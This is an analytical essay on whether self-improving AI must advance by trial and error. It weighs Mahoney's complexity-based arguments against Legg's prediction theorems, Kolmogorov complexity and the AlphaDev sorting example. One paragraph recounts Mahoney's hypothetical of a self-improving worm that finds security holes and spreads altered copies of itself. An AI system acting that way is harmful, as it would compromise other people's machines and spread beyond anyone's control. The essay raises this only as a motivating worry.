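# Whether self-improving AI must advance by trial and error

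## What the question asks

Recursive self-improvement happens when a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", but he declined to guess what principles the later machines would work by. The dispute over trial and error is about how such machines would find better designs. Some writers hold that a machine cannot work out in advance which changes will make it smarter, so it has to build variants, test them and keep the best, much as evolution does. Others think it could reason its way to a better design.

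Not every gain in performance counts as recursive. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires that the system get "better at getting better". A system that acquires more memory runs faster but is no better at improving itself, whereas one that engineers a faster kind of memory might be. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, sets a stricter test. A system's successor, meaning the changed version of itself or the new system it produces, must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue from one successor to the next. These definitions don't depend much on the word "self". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, use it in a purely structural sense. An AI that helps researchers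 build the next AI, which then helps them more, qualifies even if no program ever edits its own code.

A program that searches for better versions of its own code might, for example, have to sort its candidates by score in every round. If its sorting routine is slow, its task could be to find a faster one. Success would be recursive in Sunehag's sense, if only slightly, because the next round of search would take less work. But Sunehag points out that if every successful run takes at least one step, a task that starts at *w* steps allows at most *w* − 1 successive savings. After that, further recursive gains have to come from aiming at a different size of improvement or from giving the system more information.

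### Three claims under one name

"Self-improvement has to be evolutionary" can mean at least three things, and the evidence bears on each very differently. A few terms need defining first. Variation is *blind* when whatever proposes the changes has no information about whether they will help, and *directed* when it has some reason to expect that they will. *Selection* means making several variants, testing them and keeping those that score better. The *evaluator* is whatever does the scoring, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, a contest, another model or a person.

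The **strong claim** is that self-improvement must work by blind variation and selection. A single change would refute it if the system had reason to expect the change to help, the change did help, and it left the system better at improving itself. A defender can reply that the system was only guessing. Counting successes would settle this. If the system's proposals succeed no more often than random changes of the same size, they were guesses.

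Sunehag's framework includes a toy calculation of how much a reason helps a search. A procedure looks for the one correct string of *n* binary digits by testing candidates in order, which can take up to 2ⁿ tests. Each correct digit known in advance halves that maximum. For twenty digits, the maximum is 1,048,576 tests with no hint and 1,024 with ten digits known. A search can therefore be more or less blind, and the strong claim, read literally, concerns a system with no hint at all.

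In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone could describe a simulation in which agents raise their own intelligence by means other than random changes followed by selection from outside. He knew of none. His challenge was fair, but the lack of a known model is weak evidence that self-improving AI must advance by trial and error.

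The **middle claim** is that changes may be directed, but the system must still run candidates, and reject some, before anyone knows that one is an improvement. An informed change that works on the first attempt does not refute this, because nobody knew it would work until somebody ran it. A counterexample would be a successor that someone established was an improvement before it had ever run. Yampolskiy attributes a similar claim to the researchers Nivel and Thórisson, who insist that a system must program itself by experiment because proofs of correctness are not tractable. Their claim is about feasibility, so a person could accept it and still grant that proof would suffice given unlimited computing time.

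The **weak claim** is that whatever foresight a system uses was itself produced by earlier selection. For example, a programmer who sees at a glance that a rewrite will be faster relies on an evolved brain and memories of programs that turned out slow. Refuting the weak claim would require an example of foresight with no selection anywhere in its history. Such an example is hard to think of, because people designed every existing AI system, directly or through other machines, and people evolved. The claim is therefore fairly safe, but we can't infer from it what a system has to do next, since it could be true of a machine that never runs another trial. Someone who defends the weak claim can easily come to believe the strong one without having argued for it.

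### One routine, reached in different ways

Suppose the program's slow routine sorts three numbers and takes 18 machine instructions. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a system called AlphaDev found a version with 17, one fewer than the best human-written version. Near its end, the human-written code computes the smallest of three numbers A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the code only needs to find the smaller of A and B, which saves one instruction. The program in the example could arrive at the same saving by quite different routes, and the three claims are about those routes.

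It could flip random bits in the routine, run each mutant on test inputs and time the ones that still sort. This is blind variation and selection, as the strong claim requires. It also fits the middle claim, since the program runs candidates and discards nearly all of them. The method would be slow because, as Mankowitz and colleagues note, a single incorrect instruction can invalidate the entire algorithm. Even if it eventually worked, that would not show that no other method can.

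Alternatively, the program could detect that B is already no larger than C, propose the shorter computation for that reason, and time the result against the old routine. The proposal is directed, so the strong claim fails, at least for this step. The middle claim survives because the program still waits for the timing before it keeps the change. Waiting is reasonable because predictions of speed can be wrong. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) counted the comparisons and swaps in code built from sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap operations. Based on that count, they expected no real advantage. But when they ran the code it was significantly faster, because modern processors can execute several instructions at once and assign values conditionally without branching.

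AlphaDev belongs near this informed route. A neural network guided its search through possible instructions, and the system ran the growing routine on test sequences and scored it for correctness and for either length or measured running time. However, the network started from scratch and learned which instructions were promising from the scores of earlier attempts, which is the kind of history that the weak claim leads one to expect. A defender of the strong claim could add that the earliest attempts were close to blind, but the later proposals were still guided, even though the guidance came from those attempts.

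The program might also prove, before it runs anything, that the rewrite is correct and needs fewer steps. The proof here is short. If B is no larger than C, then C is never smaller than both A and B, so min(A, B, C) always equals min(A, B), and the new code is the old code with one instruction removed. Longer proofs can yield whole algorithms. *Proof-Based Synthesis of Sorting Algorithms Using Multisets in Theorema* (2019) starts from the statement that for every list there is a sorted list with the same elements, and extracts sorting routines from proofs of that statement, so the routines are known to sort before anyone runs them. One of them sorts part of the list and then inserts the remaining element where it belongs.

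If the goal is fewer steps, a proof of this sort is a counterexample to the middle claim. It is usually a counterexample to the strong claim too, but a brute-force method that Yampolskiy describes is an exception. The method considers every possible program up to some size and picks one that provably brings an improvement. The variation is completely blind, but a proof checker evaluates the candidates without running any of them. The method needs far too much computation to be practical, but it shows that either the strong or the middle claim can hold without the other. Proofs don't refute the weak claim, because people wrote the rules of the proof system.

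If the goal is fewer seconds, the proof is not enough. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives a plain three-number sort that two recent compilers turned into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's version. AlphaDev's routine still took between 6 and 29 percent longer than Neri's across his timings on different compilers and processors. To prove a gain in seconds, the program would need an accurate model of the processor, which somebody would have to have checked by measuring.

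Mankowitz and colleagues had reported that an exhaustive search over roughly 10³² programs proved that no routine for three numbers is shorter than 17 instructions. Neri also produced two shorter ones, one with 14 instructions that uses a loop and one with 15 that has no branches and looks up positions in a small table. The search had evidently left out some kinds of program, perhaps because Mankowitz and colleagues worked with a subset of the processor's instructions. A proof about programs holds only for the programs and the measure of efficiency that its premises describe.

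Sorting is well suited to proof because everyone agrees on what a correct output is, and the new routine has to produce the same outputs as the old. General intelligence has no such fixed specification. Yampolskiy observes that general-purpose software may get worse in one area as it gets better in another, which makes it hard to call the new version an improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) addresses this difficulty by defining "better" as better according to some evaluator. It separates *bounded* self-refinement, where the evaluator is fixed and external, from *open-ended* self-improvement, where the system also changes the criteria or the machinery by which it improves. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys study the bounded kind, and the sorting example is also bounded. A defender of the strong or the middle claim can therefore concede sorting and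 argue only about the open-ended case, where it is much less clear what a proof of improvement would prove.

### Description length and shared information

The best-known arguments for the strong claim rest on mathematics about information, and on two quantities in particular that are easy to mistake for measures of ability. Mahoney's message already listed one such argument: a computer program cannot output a program of greater algorithmic complexity. "Algorithmic complexity" is another name for Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Compare two strings of 28 digits:

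`0101010101010101010101010101`

`1101000101110010011010001110`

The short instruction "print '01' fourteen times" produces the upper string. The lower one has no evident pattern, so the obvious way to produce it is to write it out in full. The difference hardly matters for 28 digits, but at a million digits the patterned string still needs only a line of code, while a typical string of coin tosses needs a program about a million bits long. K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

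K measures only the length of a description, not the computation needed to produce the object from it. Sunehag's example is the complete table of results for a chess endgame with few pieces. The rules of chess determine every entry, so the table has a short description, but generating it takes an enormous computation. A random string has a long description but takes little computation, since a program that stores it can print it without any search.

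K also doesn't measure skill. In the essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that the fastest way to raise a system's Kolmogorov complexity is to make purposeless changes to it, because an exact description of the result must then list every change. Flipping a few thousand random bits in the sorting program will almost certainly raise its K and stop it from sorting. Any argument from K to intelligence therefore needs an extra premise that connects them, and people usually look for one in Shane Legg's theorems on prediction.

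The other quantity is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, when someone tosses a fair coin in the next room, the uncertainty about the result is one bit. If an observer sees the coin land and writes down the result, her note shares one bit with the toss, because reading it removes all the uncertainty. If she guesses without looking, the note shares nothing with the toss. If she has a poor view and is right three times in four, it shares about 0.19 bits. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where X is the toss, Y is the note, H(X) is the uncertainty about the toss before reading the note, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty after reading it.

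More exactly, variation is blind when the proposed changes have zero mutual information with the changes that would help, and directed when they have more than zero. Some writers claim that a system cut off from outside information must stop improving, based on the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information. But mutual information, like K, doesn't measure skill. An exact copy of the sorting program shares all its information with the original but runs no faster, and a log of every timing the program made shares a great deal of information with the processor that ran the tests but cannot sort numbers.

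## The argument that self-improvement must be evolutionary

Some months before Mahoney asked for a model of self-improvement without random changes and selection, he had given a reason to think there couldn't be one, in a message to a different mailing list about artificial general intelligence. Judging by the format of the list's automatic footers, he sent it between June 2007 and April 2008. Mahoney was worried about a self-improving computer worm. A program that understood software well enough to find security holes would also understand it well enough to modify itself, and a hacker could easily make it break into other machines and leave slightly altered copies there. Some copies would spread and hide better than the original, even if nobody had intended that.

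His general argument takes only four short sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. An agent cannot predict a system whose algorithmic complexity is greater than its own.
2. So it cannot understand a successor that is more complex than itself.
3. So it cannot know in advance which changes will succeed, and self-improvement "must be experimental".
4. Some altered copies will do better than others, so self-improvement is an evolutionary algorithm.

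Mahoney gets from predicting to understanding simply by putting "understand" in brackets after "predict". He also assumes that a smarter successor would be more complex, which is a separate question. For the claim about prediction, he cites Shane Legg, then a doctoral student in Switzerland and later a co-founder of DeepMind. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves something close to Mahoney's premise, but different in an important way.

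### What Legg proved

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction that rapidly learns any sequence a computer program can generate, but no program can carry it out. Legg wanted to know whether a short and elegant program could come close to it.

In Legg's setting, the data are an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A *predictor* is a program that accepts any finite string of digits, always halts, and outputs one digit as its guess of the next. It *learns to predict* a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are right. It may make any finite number of mistakes before that, and nobody has to know when it has made the last one. Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. He considers only computable sequences, which are those that some program can write out digit by digit forever. Kolmogorov complexity applies to these sequences as it does to finite strings,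 and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

For every predictor there is a computable sequence of 0s and 1s that it gets wrong every time. The first digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess before it has seen any data, and each later digit is the opposite of its guess after seeing all the digits so far. In symbols, if p(x₁…xₙ) is the guess after n digits, the next digit is xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₙ).

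Suppose a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always expects the last digit to repeat. The procedure writes 1, so the predictor guesses 1, so the procedure writes 0, and so on. The result is 101010…, a very simple pattern, but the predictor never gets a digit right. A better predictor would spot the alternation, but the procedure would then produce a different sequence on which that predictor always fails. Zhu and Kinzel had pointed this out in 1998 in *Anti-Predictable Sequences*. Legg adds that guessing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because the procedure can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each digit and write the less likely one. The predictor then does no better than tossing a coin.

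This contrary sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and a few fixed instructions for running it on the digits so far and flipping its answer. If those instructions take *c* bits, the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c. The predictor must always halt, because otherwise the program could run forever without producing the next digit.

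The theorem that Mahoney relies on has a short proof. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. But that complexity is at most K(p) + c, so K(p) is greater than n − c. Very general predictors therefore have to be long, however much time and data they get. If the extra instructions took 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits would have to be more than 999,900 bits long.

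Legg also shows that a predictor of roughly this length is enough. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, and some number h of them write digits forever. A predictor that stores h can run all the programs side by side, wait until h of them have written enough digits, and follow the first one that fits the data. Once the data are long enough, the programs that eventually stop writing are excluded, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. Storing h takes a little more than n bits, or about 1,021 bits when n is 1,000, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length. So nearly all the complexity the theorem requires can be a count of the programs that never stop writing, and it is odd to identify knowledge of that number with intelligence.

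Legg's other main result is that, beyond some value of n, no proof from a given set of axioms can show that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though infinitely many such predictors exist. A program could search through all possible proofs from the axioms until it found one for some predictor, then print that predictor and halt. This program is short, since apart from a fixed part it only has to contain the number n, and even a million takes only 20 binary digits to write. If the search ever succeeded, a short program would have produced the predictor, so the predictor's complexity would be small. But we have just seen that its complexity must be about n or more, so for large n the search never succeeds.

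The axioms have to be consistent and rich enough to express statements about predictors, and the threshold depends on the choice of axioms and programming language. For reasonable choices, Legg puts it on the order of 1,000 bits, a very low level of complexity. The SQL Slammer worm, which Mahoney's message cites as an example of a very simple program, was 376 bytes long, or about 3,000 bits.

Mahoney seems to have taken the word "experimental" from Legg as well. Just before proving the result about proofs, Legg remarks that highly complex theories are very hard to analyse, so people who want ever more general predictors will eventually have to rely mostly on experiments. In the abstract of the technical report that Mahoney cites, Legg went further and concluded that beyond a moderate level of complexity the development of powerful AI algorithms "can only be an experimental science". He extended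 the conclusion from prediction to AI on the grounds that an agent learning from rewards has to predict which actions will bring them, so limits on predictors are also limits on agents.

### One successor and every sequence

Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, sum up these results as leaving no hope for an implementable algorithm powerful enough to learn *any* computable data. Mahoney's argument instead requires that an agent can't predict one particular system, its successor, if the successor is more complex. Legg's theorem guarantees only that a predictor will fail on at least one sequence, without specifying which.

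Legg proves that simple predictors can learn some sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a million coin tosses recorded as 0s and 1s, followed by endless zeros, form a sequence with a complexity of about a million bits. Yet a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the millionth digit.

This example seems a bit unfair, because all of the complexity is in the part that the predictor gets wrong. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), has a better one, in which the million coin tosses repeat forever. Wherever one starts reading, the rest is about as complex as the whole sequence. Even so, a short program that looks for a repeating block will eventually find it and predict every later digit. The program doesn't have to contain the million tosses from the start, because it can get them from the data.

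A system that examines its own successor is in a similar position, since it can read the successor's code. A comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a forum post about a related argument, uses the example of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. An interpreter has a fixed complexity but can simulate a program of any complexity, because the extra complexity is in the code it receives as data. Mahoney's first premise is therefore false as he wrote it, since a short program can predict exactly what a much more complex successor will do if it has the successor's code and inputs and enough time.

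However, this does little to weaken the middle claim. Simulating a successor is a way of running it, so if simulation is the only way to find out what a successor does, the system still has to try its candidates before it knows whether they are any good. A serious objection would have to show that a system can learn enough about a candidate without going through its behaviour step by step.

### Length, time and computing power

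Mahoney's premise might still hold for particular successors if these much smarter machines behaved like the hardest of Legg's sequences. Legg proves that for every n there is a single sequence, with complexity of only about n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn.

But such sequences are practically impossible to compute. Legg describes a short predictor that, after seeing n digits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs whose output matches the digits so far and predicts whatever the first of these writes next. As n grows, it eventually includes the right program and gives that program enough time. It therefore learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Any program that generates a sequence needing a complex predictor must exceed that limit infinitely often. Legg notes that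 the argument also works with a much looser limit, such as 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ.

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* applies this result to the physical world, citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. Since 2ⁿ is larger than that once n exceeds 400, Hibbard concludes that the short predictor can learn any sequence our universe can generate, which would make it an elegant universal predictor for all practical purposes.

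The predictor is too slow for anyone to use. After n digits, it has to run nearly 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, or about 2²ⁿ⁺² steps for a single guess. That is about four trillion steps after 20 digits, and more than Lloyd's estimate for the entire universe after 200. Hibbard acknowledges this and leaves open whether an efficient predictor with the same reach exists.

Legg himself answers the objection that his theorem ignores time. Flipping a digit takes almost no time, so a program can produce each digit of the contrary sequence about as quickly as the predictor makes a guess. The proof therefore still works if we measure complexity by running time as well as length. A predictor that learns every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. The slow predictor was short enough to get around the original theorem, but it is enormously complex under the new measure.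 The same reasoning suggests that the answer to Hibbard's question is no. Anyone with slightly more resources than an efficient predictor needs can run it with its answers flipped, which produces a physically possible sequence that the predictor never learns.

So the limit on general prediction holds even when time is taken into account. But it applies to learning *all* the sequences in some class, and the proof uses a sequence constructed specifically to contradict the predictor. A successor could behave like that sequence if it contained a copy of its parent and always did the opposite of what the parent predicted. It would be a few instructions longer than the parent and completely unpredictable to it, but no more intelligent. Whether a system can predict its successor is therefore a separate question from whether the successor is more intelligent.

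Hibbard also studied a game in which one player tries to be unpredictable. In each round, an evader chooses a digit and a predictor tries to guess it, and both can see all the earlier rounds. He proved that for any limit on computing time there is a predictor that learns to predict every evader working within the limit, and an evader that learns to escape every predictor working within it. Either side can therefore win in the long run if it has enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents. Hibbard then ran the game with small programs that used lookup tables. A program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost, and over a broad range of settings one side eventually took all the computing resources and kept them. He could prevent this by making the players choose at random more often.

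Computing power matters more than description length in these contests, which suggests a better premise than Mahoney's. A system can't in general work out every move of a successor that does more computation than the system can. Successors will often do more, because one obvious way to improve a machine is to give it more or faster hardware. A system without enough computing power to simulate its successor may have to build the successor and watch what it does. I. J. Good's machine could be in this position even if the successor had a shorter description than the machine.

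We shouldn't read too much into this either, because the repaired premise is about predicting a successor's behaviour in detail. Legg considered whether his setting was too generous and whether limiting computing time would change the results. He found that limiting only the programs that generate the sequences makes the problem trivial, since the slow predictor then learns them all. He thought it might be reasonable to limit the predictors as well, and to ask how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it does. That would be much closer to the situation a real self-improving system faces, but he expected the analysis to be much harder and did not attempt it.

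### Knowing that a successor is better

Even a system that cannot predict its successor may be able to tell that the successor is an improvement. In the sorting example, the proof that the shorter routine works covers every possible input, so somebody could follow it without working out what the routine does with 7, 3 and 5. Similarly, a programmer can't foresee every move of a chess program that plays better than she does, because then she could play just as well. But she may still have good reasons to expect it to beat her.

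We can also construct an example in Legg's own setting. Take any predictor p and make a successor q that guesses the opposite of p until p has been right once, then copies p from then on. On p's contrary sequence, p is always wrong, so q is always right. On any other sequence, p is right at some point, and after that the two make the same guesses. Therefore q learns every sequence that p learns, as well as p's contrary sequence. We know this without running q, and we did not find q by making random changes and selecting the best result. Applying the same rule to q gives a still better predictor, and we can repeat this indefinitely.

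The improvement is tiny. The successor can learn only one more sequence, a peculiar one, and is no better than its parent at designing predictors, so this isn't recursive self-improvement and doesn't refute the strong claim. But it does refute the inference from Legg's theorem to the need for experiments. The theorem applies to every predictor in the series, so each fails on some sequence only slightly more complex than itself, yet we know in advance that each successor will learn more than its parent.

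Legg's result about proofs has a similar gap. It rules out proofs that a predictor can learn every sequence up to some high complexity. It doesn't rule out proofs that one predictor learns more than another, as the series shows. Schmidhuber's (2009) Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful, needs only proofs of the second kind. It is fair to ask whether a program could find enough of them to make progress, but Legg's theorem doesn't settle that.

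Another problem with using this theorem to argue for trial and error is that if proof can't establish that a predictor meets the absolute standard, trials can't either. A predictor may be wrong a billion times and still learn the sequence in Legg's sense, because he allows any finite number of mistakes. It may also be right a billion times and then start to fail. A finite test therefore can't settle whether a predictor will learn even one sequence, let alone all sequences of complexity up to 1,000. An evolutionary process could select predictors only for their scores on the data it used, so it might produce a predictor of the kind Legg describes without providing any way to identify it.

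"Experimental" must then mean something more modest, such as trying out algorithms on the kinds of data one cares about. This is a sensible way to develop them, and it leaves plenty of room for foresight. Zhu and Kinzel show that for any sequence on which a predictor beats chance, there is another, no more complex, on which it does worse than chance by the same margin. They infer that any predictor that performs well must rely on assumptions, usually implicit, about the problems it will be given. A designer who knows something about those problems can build suitable assumptions into the predictor before testing it. For example, an image recogniser can start from the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. Building in such assumptions is directed variation, and the limits on universal prediction are a reason to use it.

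### From experiment to evolution

Suppose self-improvement has to be experimental. Mahoney's only reason for calling it evolutionary as well is that some of the altered copies will do better than others. But some designs do better than others in every kind of engineering, and we don't usually say that bridges and aircraft come about by evolution. An engineer who tests a new wing in a wind tunnel and finds that it stalls too early will normally try to find out why, then change the shape in a way that should fix the problem. She has run an experiment and rejected a candidate, but there was only one candidate, and what she learned from its failure determined the next design.

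Some experiments don't involve choosing between candidates. Suppose a program became slower at some point in its last 1,024 revisions. A programmer can time the middle version to see whether the slowdown came before or after it, then repeat this on the half that contains the slowdown. Ten timings are enough to find the revision that caused it. She isn't trying to pick the best of the ten versions she times, and she may not keep any of them. She could also experiment on the processor, measuring how long it takes to execute each kind of instruction, and then calculate which sorting routine will be fastest without running any of them.

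These differences affect how many trials a system needs. If it makes random changes and learns only whether each one raised the score, it learns very little from a failure about what to try next. If it can find out why a change failed, a single test may rule out thousands of other changes that would have failed for the same reason. Both methods are experimental, but the second could be much faster.

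A defender of Mahoney might count an old version and a new one as two variants, and keeping the better one as selection. The word can be used that way, but then every test that could lead someone to reject a change is selection, and calling self-improvement evolutionary adds nothing to calling it experimental. The conclusion would leave open whether the changes are blind and how many variants a system has to make, which were the points in dispute.

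Mahoney may not have meant to exclude directed changes in this message. He illustrates it with Core Wars, a game in which programs compete inside a computer's memory, and imagines programs that must reproduce and acquire computing resources as fast as possible. One strategy is for a program to make "intelligent" changes to its copies, much as a programmer might rewrite a line of code. Another is to flip bits at random and make up for the many failures by reproducing faster. He compares the first to slow reproduction in humans and the second to fast reproduction in insects and bacteria, and considers both effective. So his evolutionary algorithm allows foresight, as long as the environment determines which copies survive. On that reading, he was defending something close to the middle claim, although his June 2008 request for a model is closer to the strong one.

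Legg's theorems can't support the strong claim in either message. They concern how long a predictor must be and what anyone can prove about it, whether it was found by flipping bits or by thinking. They give the middle claim some support, but only for systems that aim at extreme generality. A system trying to build a successor that could learn every sequence of complexity up to, say, 10,000 bits could never prove that it had succeeded, and any confidence in a candidate would have to come partly from running it. Very few improvements have to meet such a standard. A system trying to get better at designing chips, or at improving its own search procedure, needs a successor that does better on the problems it will face, and Legg's results leave open how much of that it could work out beforehand.

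## Whether a smarter program must be a more complex one

In June 2008, Mahoney listed the argument that a program cannot output one of greater algorithmic complexity. This argument doesn't depend on predicting anything. He gives it one line and leaves readers to add that a smarter machine would have to be more complex, so no machine could build one. At face value, that would rule out self-improvement by any method, including evolution. It would support trial and error only if random changes could supply the missing complexity and design could not.

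### How complex a program's output can be

The theorem behind Mahoney's line is easy to prove. Suppose a program p prints an object y when run on an input x. Then p and x, together with the fixed instruction "run this program on this input", are a description of y. If that instruction takes c bits, K(y) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c. A program with no input can therefore print only objects that are at most c bits more complex than itself. If a million-bit program prints a trillion digits, the complexity of those digits is still at most a million bits plus c.

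Mahoney's wording leaves out the constant, and without it the claim is false. Another member of the list, Peter de Blanc, showed this a week later, in a message that McCabe (2008) quotes in a reply. De Blanc imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher than its own, as does each of its descendants. This produces infinitely many different machines. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so the series must eventually include one that is more complex. The parent of the earliest such machine is no more complex than the first, so it has built a machine more complex than itself.

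The growth is extremely slow. A description of machine number n needs only a description of the first machine and the number n. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a million generations add about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends, and a billion generations add about 30. Complexity doesn't rise at every step. Machine 1,000,000 is probably simpler than machine 739,201, because its number has a shorter description. None of these machines can do anything that the first one couldn't.

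Mahoney arrived at the same slow growth in *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*, which he announced on the list in September 2008. Yampolskiy reports its definitions. A goal is a function G that gives every possible output a score. P(t) is the number program P outputs when given t as input and t steps to run, or 0 if it hasn't finished by then. P has the goal G if, from some point on, more time never lowers its score and the score never reaches a maximum. One program improves on another if both have the goal and the first scores higher for some t, subject to a further condition on longer running times. A program is recursively self-improving if, given the input −1, it outputs a program that improves on it, which does the same, and so on forever.

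Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program in such a series grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The reasoning is the same as for the model numbers, since the first program and n are enough to reconstruct the nth. Yampolskiy concludes that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. But by Mahoney's definition every program in the series improves on the one before, so the proof also shows that improvement can go on forever while complexity hardly rises.

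Suppose the goal is to output the largest number possible. Program 1 prints t, program 2 prints 2t, program 3 prints 3t, and so on, so the model number now affects the score. Each program prints the next one when it receives −1. After a million generations, the score for the same t is a million times higher, and the program is about 20 bits more complex.

This is hardly what people mean by growing intelligence, and Mahoney himself called the self-improving program he wrote for the paper "rather trivial". Denis (2008), a list member, objected that there is no real difference between a program's code and its data, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion. Mahoney agreed that, under his definitions, a program that rewrites itself doesn't differ from a simple program whose output would improve if it ran longer. He then proposed another criterion, that a self-improving system uses no outside information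 that wasn't available at the start. Its agents would have to know the goal, be able to compute it, and test themselves or their offspring for progress. He thought books on how to write books might qualify, but human education and evolution would not.

The complexity bound significantly constrains a system only in a closed loop, which is the case the new criterion describes. A system that reads books or times its own code has an input x, and K(x) can be arbitrarily large. McCabe similarly remarks that the input to any real device will be enormously complex.

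### The missing premise

In 2023 a Twitter user called atroyn set out the steps that Mahoney had skipped. As *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes it, the argument is roughly this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world more accurately, so it expresses more of the world's complexity and must be more complex itself.
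4. Recursive self-improvement needs a program that outputs a more intelligent one, and therefore a more complex one.
5. No program can do that.

The last step is right for a program with no input, give or take the constant, but the third step is flawed. The forum reply points out that a good rule for turning observations into predictions can be short. An ideal reasoner needs only a starting set of probabilities, a rule for updating them and a way to approximate the calculation so that it can be done. An exact description of a bad reasoner has to include the particular mistakes it makes in thousands of different cases, so a bad reasoner can be far more complex than the ideal one and worse at everything.

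A commenter on the reply gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred points on the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the starting position, the velocity and the strength of gravity, and calculates a parabola. If the hundred points contain measurement errors, no short formula reproduces them exactly, so the first program is more complex as well as less accurate. Replacing it with the second would improve accuracy and lower complexity.

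In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky goes further and describes cases where complexity is no guide to power. The whole universe, across all of space and time, might have a complexity of only about 500 bits, if the laws of physics can be written down in that many. The Earth alone would be far more complex than the whole universe, because a description would have to pick it out from everything else those laws produce. He then imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and eventually builds a civilisation across many galaxies. That civilisation, with all its science, has a complexity of 400 bits, much less than one human brain, but it would be strange to conclude that the brain is more intelligent.

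McCabe gives a more familiar example, which avoids the objection that nobody will ever run such a program. He notes that a billion PCs probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of one PC's, but they are far more useful and can do far more thinking. If the machines are identical, the instruction to make a billion copies adds only about 30 bits to the complexity of one.

Yudkowsky also considers a more careful way to connect complexity with ability, using the halting problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for all others. A program that does it for every program up to a certain length must itself be about that complex. Legg's theorem sets a similar requirement for a predictor that learns every sequence up to a certain complexity. Complexity is necessary for the ability but not sufficient, so it doesn't follow that a system could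 solve more cases by becoming more complex.

One set of extra bits that would help is the longest-running program among all those up to n bits long that eventually stop. A solver that stores this program can run it alongside any other program of up to n bits, and if the other is still running when the stored one stops, the other will never stop. So a solver needs only about n extra bits, but there is no general method for finding the right ones. Trials don't help much, because a program that has run for a trillion steps may still stop later.

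Outside information doesn't easily help either. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes the correct answers. A system that couldn't already solve the problem would have no good reason to trust the light, unless the system's makers had built it to do so. The computer scientist Levin argues in *Forbidden Information* that creating significant information about a specific mathematical sequence is impossible. If so, one very general kind of mathematical ability is limited, but this gives evolution no advantage over design.

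### The shortest program at each level of skill

Some of atroyn's readers thought he had been misunderstood, and that his argument concerns only the shortest program at each level of skill. Read that way, the argument is largely correct. Let m(s) be the length of the shortest program that scores at least s on some test of prediction. Any program that scores at least 80 also scores at least 70, so m(80) can't be smaller than m(70). If a parent is the shortest program at its level, a better successor can't be simpler than the parent.

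However, as another commenter replied, most programs are not the shortest at their level of skill, and the first self-improving program that people write almost certainly won't be. Suppose it is ten million bits long and a program of one million bits could match its score. It could then have a long series of successors, each better and simpler than the one before. Even the shortest program at a given level could have a better successor of the same length or up to c bits longer. The argument works only if the minimum length rises steeply with skill.

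For some skills, the complexity required hardly rises at all. A chess program containing only the rules and an instruction to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly and probably fit on a few pages. No level of chess skill requires a more complex program. This one would take impractically long to choose a move, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time.

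A defender of the argument might therefore add a time limit, such as one second per move. Strong players may then need long programs, because they have to store knowledge that they don't have time to work out. But under a time limit, it is no longer true that a program's output can't be much more complex than the program itself. A short program can spend months calculating the best move in every position of a chess endgame, then put the resulting table into a successor that only has to look the moves up. If we measure complexity by counting only programs that answer within a second, the successor may be far more complex than its parent, which produced it by working for longer. The argument needs outputs to be limited in this way and great skill to require complexity, but the limit on outputs holds only when time is unlimited, and great skill may then need very little complexity.

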